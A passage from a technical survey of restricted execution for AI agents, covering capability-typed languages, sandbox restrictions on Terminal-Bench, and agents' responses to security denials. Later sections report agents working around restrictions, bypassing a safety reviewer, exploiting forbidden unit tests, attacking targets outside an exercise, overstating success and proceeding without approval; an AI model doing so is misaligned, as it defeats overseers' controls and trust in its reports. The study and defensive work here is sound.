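The compiler rejected `r.status` because `r` might be null, even though the program checks for null first. The error message includes this reason and a suggested fix, which is to add `.nn` to assert that the value is not null.

Errors about permissions require more understanding. One agent asked for access to a folder and tried to return a list of file handles for later use. TACIT ends the access when the block of code that requested it finishes, so the compiler rejected the code. The agent had to read the files inside the block instead. In another case, an agent wrote a helper function with a parameter of type `FileEntry`, which means that the value carries no capabilities. A file handle does carry one, so the type should have been `FileEntry^`. The compiler reported that a capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", which is accurate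 but hard to understand without knowing the system.

### Is a new language safer than a familiar one?

A designer could avoid some of these problems with a new language that has only safe features. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend this for planning programs. They argue that even restricted Python keeps features that make it hard to analyse, such as types that are checked only at run time. Their proposed language would have limited loops and simple function calls.

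Odersky and colleagues argue against a new language because models learn from examples people have written, and a new language has none. Older models given little help scored very low in Gleam and MoonBit, which supports the concern for those models.

A small demonstration by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, shows both the difficulty and a possible answer. They created a language called LLMBDA and asked GPT-5.2 to write the factorial function in it. The prompt included a summary of the syntax, and a loop returned any syntax error to the model. GPT-5.2 produced valid syntax in the third round:

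```
λf.λn. (if (n == 0) then 1 else (n * (f (n - 1))))
```

The loop checked only the syntax. The result is not yet a complete factorial function, because it takes `f`, the function it calls for smaller numbers, as an argument. The program still has to pass this result to `fix`, which LLMBDA uses for recursion. One example can't establish a success rate.

### Writing the program before seeing the data

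CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts both the language and what the model can see. Before any code runs, a planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a Python program that specifies every step (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A second model can read documents for the program, but it can't call tools.

If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan might look like this:

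```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
account = qllm(f"Give only the account number: {bill}")
amount = qllm(f"Give only the amount: {bill}")
send_money(recipient=account, amount=float(amount))
```

`qllm` sends a question to the second model. The planner never sees the bill, so it has to anticipate what the answers will look like. If the second model replies with `1,200.00`, the last line fails because `float` doesn't accept commas:

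```
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200.00'
```

A more careful plan would ask for the amount without commas or a currency symbol.

CaMeL's language is also smaller than Monty's. According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL programs can't define their own functions, so both versions of the unpaid-orders program would be invalid.

Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with published results for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks in four areas. In TACIT's version, the model also works with data it can't see, because most functions that read messages or files return `Classified` values. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

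| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Only some of the two systems' scores are close, although the paper describes the scores as comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT scored 28.5 percentage points lower than the other system on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored almost 63 points higher on travel tasks. The systems differ in language, prompts and the division of work between models, so these figures can't show which language is easier to write. They do show that the same restricted system can work well with one model and fail almost completely with another.

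### Why return formats need documentation

A model that writes a whole program has to write the code that handles a tool's result before receiving that result. It therefore needs information in advance about the result's structure, including the names of fields and whether a number arrives as a number or as text. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives the result before it generates the next step.

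In the unpaid-orders program, suppose `get_orders` stores each total as a `Decimal`, Python's type for exact decimal numbers. Code Mode converts such values to text when it passes them to Monty, so the last line would fail:

```
sum(unpaid_totals())
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'
```

The model can avoid the error if the function's description identifies `total` as text. Code Mode generates this description from the tool's return schema, a formal specification of its output. If the developer hasn't provided a schema, the description gives the return type only as `Any`, and the model has to guess. Pydantic warns developers about every tool without a schema.

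In Code Mode, a model can easily correct a wrong guess by returning a sample result, inspecting it and writing a second program. This is harder when the data is confidential, so TACIT's descriptions list the fields of every type. For example, a model told that an `Email` has a `sender`, a `subject` and a `body` can write a program that summarises messages without seeing any of them.

Hidden data also makes errors harder to diagnose. If a function inside TACIT's `map` crashes, the system hides the error message because it might contain part of the confidential value. The program looks successful to the model, but the user receives an empty answer. The prompt for AgentDojo tells models to return an explanation, such as "No matching file found", instead of raising an error.

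### The cost of the language and the cost of the policy

A restricted system can fail at a task because the model can't express the solution in the language, or because a policy blocks a correct program. CaMeL's policies track where each value came from and determine whether a tool may use it. In the bill example, the account number comes from a file that someone else may have written. A strict policy would block the payment even though the user asked for it and the plan is correct.

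Two comparisons separate these costs:

cost of the language and planning method = success with ordinary tools − success in the restricted system without policies

cost of the policy = success without policies − success with policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents that delegate work to each other, and tested it with five models and no policies. Task success fell compared with ordinary agents, but the drop tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Policy refusals can't explain the drop, so it must come from the restricted language, the need to plan without seeing data, or the way the agents exchange information. Models should handle all three better as they improve at programming.

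The policies reduced task success much more in a 2026 comparison by Garby and colleagues, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The language and the planning method stayed the same, so the checks caused the loss. Banking is a demanding case because many ordinary requests involve using information from a document or an earlier transaction to make a payment. Better programming can't help if the policy forbids the only way to complete the task.

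Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, in LLMBDA. Randori always enforces its rules, yet its task success rate was within the margin of error of the rate for CaMeL without policies. Strict enforcement therefore doesn't have to halve task success.

One possible reason is that LLMBDA allows explicit exceptions. Every value has a label that records whether it is untrusted, secret or both, and any result calculated from it inherits the label. A program can use the `endorse` operation to mark a value as trusted, for example after checking an account number against a list of approved payees. Reviewers can find each exception in the code. But Randori and CaMeL differ in many ways, and the comparison covers only one group of tasks, so it doesn't show that `endorse` caused the difference.

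TACIT's results also suggest that a policy can do little to reduce task completion when the tasks suit it. Odersky and colleagues ran 12 tasks on a software project, each in ten variations, with and without the `Classified` wrapper, using the same language in both conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the runs with the wrapper and 83.3% without it. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it.

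The wrapper probably didn't make Sonnet better at the tasks. The files in these runs contained hostile instructions, and without the wrapper Sonnet sometimes stopped to warn the user or ran out of time. The researchers also designed the tasks so an agent could complete them within the rules, and a company can't assume that its own tasks allow this.

A refused payment counts as a failure on a benchmark, but in a real bank it may be better than a payment to the wrong account. A system could ask the user instead of refusing. Tallam and Miller propose allowing low-risk actions such as reading a calendar, asking for a quick confirmation before medium-risk ones, and keeping full checks for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. Under their proposal, the bill would still need strong approval, but the agent could finish the task once the user gave it. They did not test this on an agent.

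## What happens when security rules block an agent's actions?

On an ordinary Linux machine, an agent can write in any language, but the operating system or network may still block what its commands try to do. *Permission Denied*, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026, measures the effect of such refusals. Strict rules lowered the success rate and raised the running cost of each of the 12 agents studied. Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or submitted work that failed the tests, and few came from agents that quit early.

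### Three levels of restriction

Each of the 12 agents is a model paired with a harness. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four models in Terminus-2. The agents worked on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling a large program from source or setting up a web server. Every task in *Terminal-Bench* (2026) comes with its own environment, a human-written solution, and a set of tests. Each agent attempted each task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 trials.

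| Level | Administrator rights | Where the agent can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Yes | Anywhere | Open |
| Non-root | No | Wherever an ordinary user can | Open, except for the sandbox provider's own controls |
| Strict | No, and no program can regain them | Its workspace, temporary folders and caches | 205 permitted domains |

Root is the administrator account on Linux. Davidovich and colleagues matched the strict limits to security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency, but don't claim that their set-up complies with any standard.

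The list of permitted domains was adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, with no domains added to suit the tasks. It includes GitHub, PyPI and Ubuntu's package archive, but not Debian's archive or Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The official solutions to 36 tasks need 30 different domains, only 9 of which are on the list.

Before each trial, automatic checks confirmed that forbidden operations and some common ways around the rules failed, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required check failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started another, so a faulty set-up could not count against an agent.

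### Which tasks were still possible?

An agent shouldn't be blamed for failing a task that the rules made impossible, so Davidovich and colleagues ran all 89 official solutions at the strict level, and 50 still passed. For the other 39 tasks, they looked for a different solution within the rules and found one for 32.

Some of these 32 were easy. The official solution to a log-summarising task installs text tools from Debian's archive, which the proxy blocks, but the task doesn't need them. Others took ingenuity. One task requires a Git server that a user can log in to over SSH, a protocol for remote access. The official solution creates a user account and runs the SSH server as root. The researchers instead wrote a small SSH server in Python that accepts the expected login even though the machine has no such account.

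Five of the 32 solutions passed only after the researchers corrected the tests. In one of these tasks, the agent must build SQLite, a small database program, and make it available as a command. An agent without administrator rights can do this in its own workspace, but the test checked only the place where an administrator would install the program. The corrected test accepts either place, and the researchers applied it at every level. With this test, agents succeeded in 80.6% of strict trials, compared with 97.2% of unrestricted ones.

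Seven tasks remained impossible. Six require the agent to put files in a folder that is now read-only, and the seventh requires it to count the tokens in a dataset from a blocked host. At least 13 strict trials of the seventh task still passed, because the agents submitted the correct number, 79586, without counting. They may have memorised it from training data. The test checks only whether the number appears in the answer file, so these trials count as successes in the overall results.

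The other 82 tasks are possible, but that doesn't mean they were easy for the agents. The researchers knew the rules when they wrote their solutions, while the agents had to discover the rules from error messages within a time limit.

### The loss of success and the rise in cost

The table compares the unrestricted and strict levels. Drops are in percentage points, and cost is the average for attempting all 89 tasks once.

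| Model | Success, unrestricted (%) | Success, strict (%) | Drop, all tasks | Drop, 82 solvable tasks | Cost, unrestricted ($) | Cost, strict ($) | Rise in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 74.9 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 46 | 123 | 167.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 74.2 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 46 | 59 | 29.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 316 | 375 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 123 | 164 | 33.0 |
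| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 215 | 290 | 34.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19 | 26 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 25 | 30 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 20 | 27 | 34.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 54.7 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 25 | 37 | 46.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 55.8 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 30 | 39 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 53.9 | 18.0 | 12.2 | 13 | 15 | 16.0 |
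| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 114 | 138 | 21.4 |

A good score without restrictions did not guarantee a good score with them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 1.5 points apart without restrictions, but 8.2 points apart at the strict level.

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and by far the largest rise in cost. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that restrictions mainly raise costs for some agents and mainly cause failures for others, but Grok is the only clear example of the first group. Among the other 11 agents, the drop in success and the rise in cost are practically uncorrelated.

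A company choosing an agent should still test candidates under its own security rules. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same without restrictions. At the strict level, their success rates were less than a percentage point apart, but Grok cost more than twice as much.

The restrictions also slowed agents that succeeded. When the same agent passed the same task at both levels, the strict run took 13% more time and used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens on average.

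### How the additional failures ended

The next table shows how trials of the 82 solvable tasks ended, as a percentage of the 2,952 trials at each level. It omits a small number of trials that ended in technical errors.

| Outcome | Unrestricted | Non-root | Strict | Change, unrestricted to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 | −7.4 |
| Timeout | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 | +4.4 |
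| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 | +2.7 |
| Early stop | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | +0.3 |

The strict rules raised the failure rate by 7.4 percentage points, or about 218 trials. Timeouts account for about 130 of these (59%), wrong solutions for about 80 (36%), and early stops for about 9 (4%).

Individual agents' scores on the solvable tasks drop by an average of 8.6 points, more than 7.4. The two figures probably differ because the individual scores come from the original tests and the outcome table comes from the corrected ones.

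Losing administrator rights lowered success by 5.6 points, about three-quarters of the total loss, and accounted for the whole increase in wrong solutions. When the strict network and file rules were then added, nearly all the additional failures were timeouts. This makes sense if agents can usually find another source for a blocked download but need time to do so. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit, which the study did not try.

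A failed solution can contain much correct work. In one task, agents had to fit a statistical model in R using Stan, a package for this kind of analysis. In 31 of the 36 strict trials, the main addresses of CRAN, R's package repository, returned HTTP 403. The agents tried other mirrors and eventually found the package in a permitted Linux archive. Their estimates were right in all but two trials, but all 36 trials failed. Each agent had set the package's location in its own script, but the tests opened a new R session, which couldn't find the package. The researchers' solution added a short wrapper that sets the location whenever R starts.

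The figure for early stops probably understates how often agents gave up, because it counts only unusually short trials. An agent that gave up after half an hour would usually count as a wrong solution. The types of failure also varied by agent: Terminus-2 accounted for most of the additional timeouts, while Codex's failures were almost all wrong solutions.

Agents also keep trying when no permitted route exists. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a read-only source folder. On average, the agents had enough evidence to recognise the obstacle after 7.5 steps, but then made 38.9 more tool calls. In 34.0% of runs they used up all 80 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, however, always stopped before the limit.

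Persistence was wasted effort in those tasks, but it could lead to success in most Terminal-Bench tasks. A bare error message doesn't indicate which kind of task an agent is facing.

### The cost of building another route

Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks more closely by running GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each, both with and without the strict rules. One task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler. The other used Caffe, a machine-learning library, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

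The median cost rose by a factor of 2.9 for CompCert and 3.0 for Caffe. Success on CompCert stayed at 84%, but success on Caffe fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a company would pay the higher price whether or not the agent succeeded. Across all 89 tasks, this agent's costs rose by only 16.0%, the smallest increase of any agent, so an average can hide large increases on particular tasks.

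The researchers attribute 97% of the cost shift in these two tasks to workarounds. The agent abandoned the blocked route and compiled its tools from source or found the data somewhere else. CompCert, for instance, needs a compiler for the language OCaml. With administrator rights, an agent can install one with a single command:

```
apt-get install ocaml
```

At the strict level it can download the package and unpack it in the workspace instead:

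```
apt-get download ocaml
dpkg -x ocaml_*.deb /app/tools
```

This simplifies a method the researchers used in several of their own solutions. The agent has to do the same for every package that OCaml depends on, and then point each program to the files. For CompCert, it also has to build the proof-checking system Coq from source.

Unpacking Ubuntu packages this way is a permitted alternative, because the packages come from an archive on the list and nothing outside the workspace changes. Other routes are more debatable, including some of the researchers' own. One task needs a model from Hugging Face, which the proxy blocks. The researchers' solution downloads an identical copy from an Amazon storage address, which works because the list permits every address under `amazonaws.com`. If a company had blocked Hugging Face to keep out unreviewed models, this route would be a bypass.

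Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the rules cost but didn't measure how well they protect anything. The 97% therefore shows where the money went, but it doesn't show how many of the workarounds a security team would accept.

### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Most of the harm from the restrictions occurred on tasks whose official solution no longer worked. In the table, the cost multiple is the average ratio of strict to unrestricted cost. Every combination of agent and task has equal weight, so a cheap task affects the average as much as an expensive one.

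| Official solution at the strict level | Tasks | Success, unrestricted (%) | Success, strict (%) | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 1.14 |
| Fails, but another solution exists | 32 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 2.59 |

The first group lost 2.0 points, which could be due to chance, and the second lost 15.8. Weighting these by the number of tasks reproduces the overall drop:

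(50 × 2.0 + 32 × 15.8) / 82 ≈ 7.4

The 32 tasks contribute 506 of the 606 in the brackets, or 83.5% of the additional failures. Both groups had similar success rates without restrictions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain this.

Adding the seven impossible tasks to the other 32 raises the cost multiple from 2.59 to 3.48, so agents evidently spent a lot on tasks they had no legitimate way to complete.

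Running an official solution under the rules takes much less computing than running 12 agents, so it is a useful early warning. The warning is rough, since agents still solved more than half of the affected tasks. A solution may also break at a step the task doesn't need, as in the log-file example. Everyday work has no official solution, but a company could try the same check with scripts from jobs its staff have already finished.

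### Are repeated denials a sign of probing?

Davidovich and colleagues counted denials in the 2,051 strict trials with complete logs. The agent met at least one denial in 675 of them, about a third. Network denials were by far the most common.

| Rule | Trials with a denial | Total denials | Average per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
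| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Affected trials averaged 10.5 refused connections, and the researchers estimate that 62% of network denials were repeat attempts at a destination that had already failed in the same trial. The other 38% were first attempts, so each affected trial tried about four different destinations on average, two or three times each. Trying four sources for a package is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know which ones the rules permit, even though the number of refusals could look like a search for gaps in the restrictions.

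The repeats may not be the agent's decision at all. By default, pip, Python's package installer, makes up to five attempts to establish a connection. A user of the hosting service PythonAnywhere posted the result of a single install command in a forum thread called *Getting 403 Forbidden when running any pip install command*. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=4, ...)): 403 Forbidden
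WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=3, ...)): 403 Forbidden
WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=2, ...)): 403 Forbidden
WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=1, ...)): 403 Forbidden
WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=0, ...)): 403 Forbidden
```

The number after `total` shows how many retries are left. One command can therefore produce six denials, one from the original request and five from retries. Two such commands would produce 12, which is above the average of 10.5.

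Automatic retries are a less convincing explanation for the extreme cases. One trial had 171 network denials, and another had 86 attempts to reach the same blocked destination. At six denials per command, those 86 attempts would take about 15 commands. The agent may have kept trying, or it may have run a script that tried many times.

There were no repeated attempts after errors about read-only files or forbidden system operations. This could be because agents recognise those errors as final, or because ordinary tools don't retry after them.

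The proxy's log shows that a machine contacted a blocked address again, but not why. Davidovich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a deliberate retry from an automatic one. Matching every denial to the command that caused it would make it much easier to tell the two apart. Even a deliberate retry can be innocent, because an agent may be checking whether the fault was temporary.

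A high number of denials isn't a reliable sign of failure. On the 32 affected tasks, failed trials averaged 5.9 denials and successful ones 2.2. But on the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, failed trials averaged fewer denials than successful ones, 0.7 compared with 1.0. Five tasks accounted for 53% of all denials, and 14 tasks had none.

The real totals are higher, because more than a third of the strict trials had incomplete logs. The gaps are uneven across agents. Grok 4.5, which had the largest rise in cost, contributes little to these counts because only 213 of its 801 trials across the three levels had complete logs.

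### One benchmark, with three trials per task

All of these results come from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other kinds of work. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of the benchmark, and correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points. Davidovich and colleagues used the corrected version but still found five tests that failed valid solutions under the restrictions.

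Three trials per task are enough to show that the restrictions reduce performance, but not to rank agents with similar scores. The standard deviation across the three trials reached 4.8 points for one agent. Four agents scored slightly higher at the strict level than at the non-root level, probably by chance.

Claude Fable 5's scores depend on the harness and also reflect a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters redirected 29.9% of Fable 5's requests to it. Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted 98 trials in total, but they did not do so more often at the strict level, so they can't explain the drop in success.

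Accomplish AI paid for all the trials, and the researchers describe its staff as their colleagues. The researchers have released their testing software, Boundary-Bench, so that others can repeat the experiment. Repeating it with newer models would be useful because GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% without these restrictions in September, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, compared with 83.9% for the best agent in the study.

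### Would it help to tell agents the rules?

The agents received no description of the rules at any of the three levels. The results therefore combine the effect of working under restrictions with the effect of having to discover them, and a company that gave its agents a list of permitted domains and folders might see a smaller drop in performance.

Two experiments on other kinds of task suggest that information helps an agent after its action is blocked. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on customer-service tasks. A separate program blocked any action that broke a written policy. In one condition the model received only a notice that its action had not run, and in the other it also received the name of the rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

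When denials came with an explanation, blocked actions fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that the model later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success was 72.7% without the policy program, 68.9% with unexplained denials and 70.9% with explained ones. The difference between explained and unexplained denials in task success could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

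The wording of the explanation also affects whether an agent recovers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compared error messages from tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent lacked a permission and the message gave only the cause, the agent ended its turn without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. The recovery rate rose to 28% when the message included an instruction to re-authorise, and to 53% when it included the name of the login tool.

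Both experiments gave the information after a denial, and neither involved coding under operating-system restrictions. A direct test would repeat the strict level of *Permission Denied* with the rules in the prompt. Knowing the rules should reduce the time agents spend trying blocked addresses. It would probably save less time on tasks such as CompCert, where an agent that knows every rule still has to assemble its tools without administrator rights.

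## When do agents report a restriction, and when do they work around it?

When a security rule blocks an action, an agent can retry it, find a permitted alternative, bypass the rule or report the problem. Its choice depends on the model, how clear the rule is, and whether reporting the problem is an acceptable result under its instructions. Newer models seem to work around restrictions less often, but it's unclear why.

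### One blocked download, four responses

Suppose a user asks an agent to save some sales figures as an Excel file. The agent tries to install openpyxl, a Python package for Excel files, but the company's proxy refuses the connection to PyPI. Shortened, the output looks like this:

```
pip install openpyxl
WARNING: Retrying (Retry(total=0, ...)): 403 Forbidden
ERROR: No matching distribution found for openpyxl
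```

The agent could respond in four ways:

- A retry would run the same command again.
- A permitted alternative would be to install openpyxl from the company's own package index, which holds reviewed copies.
- A bypass would bring in an unreviewed copy through some channel that the company forgot to block. The package may be identical, but the company no longer controls what enters its network.
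- A report might read: "The proxy refused PyPI, and the company index has no copy of openpyxl. Could someone add it, or is a CSV file enough?"

An agent can also obey the rule without reporting it. If it delivers a CSV file and never mentions the refusal, the user may not find out why the Excel file is missing.

The right response depends on the cause of the error, which the output doesn't show. The last line of the output is misleading because pip prints the same message when a package doesn't exist.

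| Cause | Example | Evidence that would reveal it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The proxy has failed to load its list of permitted sites | The same request works a minute later | Wait and retry |
| Missing setting | pip should use the company index, but nobody configured it on this machine | The project's setup instructions name the index | Apply the documented setting |
| Deliberate prohibition | The company blocks PyPI to keep out unreviewed packages | A written policy, or an explanation in the error | Use a reviewed copy or report |

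Retrying once and checking the setup instructions are usually harmless in all three cases, so an agent can reasonably do both before it decides. It should not retry if the denial message forbids it.

### A rule with nothing to enforce it

The proxy blocks PyPI whatever the agent does, but it can't block a route that its designers overlooked. On such a route, the only protection is the agent's willingness to follow the rule. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) tested a rule of this kind, which existed only as a sentence in the prompt.

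Five models received the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, each with a short description of the program to write. Some prompts also included all or about half of the unit tests used to judge the program. Two conditions added an instruction about the tests, "You must NOT use them to write your code". The table gives pass@1 as a percentage.

| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
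|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| Average | 21.1 | 45.9 | 47.1 | 36.4 | 35.3 |

The average score more than doubled when models could see all the tests, and forbidding them to use the tests barely changed that score. Four of the five models scored slightly higher with the ban than without it.

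Ben Sghaier and colleagues then read the programs for more than 30 tasks and found that the models used four strategies. The most common was to adjust the program to match the tests. For example, one description asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote code that took an ordinary file path, but with them the code handled only addresses that begin with `file://`, the form the tests use.

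Some programs copied material from the tests, which could cause errors. One task required the program to raise an exception when data was missing. OpenCoder 8B solved it when given half the tests, but when given all of them, it copied an empty dictionary from a test and no longer raised the exception. Other programs passed but became harder to reuse. One by Phi-4 went from four separate functions to at most one. On easy tasks, such as simulating dice rolls, the models wrote much the same code in every condition. The researchers chose tasks where the programs differed most, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common each strategy is.

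The paper concludes that models systematically disregard explicit prohibitions. The scores show that the ban on using the tests failed to remove their influence, but they don't show that the models chose to disobey. Models can't reliably ignore part of their prompt, and a model might take "use" to mean only "copy". Some descriptions also left out details that the tests required, such as the exact wording of an error message, so a program written without regard to the tests could pass only by luck.

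The ban had some effect on Ministral 8B's code. The model added or removed 41 lines on average when it could use all the tests, and 18 when it was banned from using them, compared with the programs it wrote without tests. Much of that difference may be comments or blank lines, because the number of lines of code hardly changed. GPT-5 nano's programs changed by about the same amount with and without the ban.

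All five models are small, and none is close to the leading models of December 2026. But leaving information out of the prompt, the simplest way to keep a program from depending on it, works for any model.

### How often agents work around denials

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests of how models react to restrictions. In one, a second model acting as a reviewer has just rejected an action as unsafe and told the agent not to attempt anything substantially similar. The agent can stop or look for a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries something similar or tries to bypass the reviewer. In another, the restriction comes from the environment, for example as an access error, and the agent fails if it works around the restriction in a way that defeats its purpose.

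| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed after a reviewer's denial | 5 | 0 |
| Worked around a restriction in the environment | 64 | 19 |
| Circumvented a restriction in office tasks that had a safe solution | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Received a severe flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |

The first two rows are for the highest reasoning setting. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures after a reviewer's denial were retries, and it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in only 0.3% of runs. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 7.3%, and GPT-6 Astra again made no such attempts.

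GPT-5.6 Sol failed far more often when the restriction came from the environment (64%) than when it came from a reviewer (5%), possibly because the reviewer's decision comes with an explanation and an instruction, while an access error may include neither. The tests also used different tasks and definitions of failure, so the gap doesn't measure how much an explanation helps.

The last row comes from a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its final turn and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending, while another model imitated the tools. A monitor then checked for misaligned behaviour. A severe flag means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 severe flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. These include problems unrelated to restrictions, such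 as deleting data without approval, so they aren't a count of bypasses. Milder flags, often for overstating success, occurred in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card also reports a low rate, with incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found that in these incidents the models were pursuing the user's task, not an independent goal. During external testing, a partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The two companies count different things, so their percentages can't be used to compare how well their models behave.

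Reporting a restriction honestly is a separate skill from obeying it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a task needed a search tool that wasn't available. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

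### Telling agents to stop, ask or continue

In a 2026 experiment with read-only files, coding agents often completed their tasks despite the lock. They reliably avoided this only when explicitly instructed to stop and report.

Telling models to ask first can also help. OpenAI tested its models on the office tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to pause for the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, perhaps because it had less room to improve.

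GPT-6 Astra was much less likely to attack targets outside a security exercise when the rules explicitly ruled out using the internet, according to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute that OpenAI describes in the same card. In these simulated exercises, internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, compared with 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out.

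Asking for permission works only if the agent waits for an answer. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra often asked the user before certain actions (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A harness that automatically sends "please continue" could therefore undermine an instruction to ask. A safer harness would block the action until a person approves it.

Agents can also be too cautious and ask for approvals they don't need. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a developer guide published in November 2026, warns that the model sometimes ends long tasks early at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, especially at lower reasoning settings, and suggests adding an instruction to be persistent. A developer who adds one should probably state the exceptions as well, or an agent may also try to get around security rules. For the Excel task, the instructions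 could say to retry timeouts, use the company index if PyPI is unavailable, and stop and report if neither works.

### Three possible explanations

An agent may work around a restriction because it doesn't recognise that a rule exists. A bare 403 error fits this explanation well, as does the drop from 12% to 0.4% after the rules mentioned the internet. But in a subset of those runs, chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning considered the limits of the exercise every time. It had at least noticed that there might be a rule, and it still often crossed the limits.

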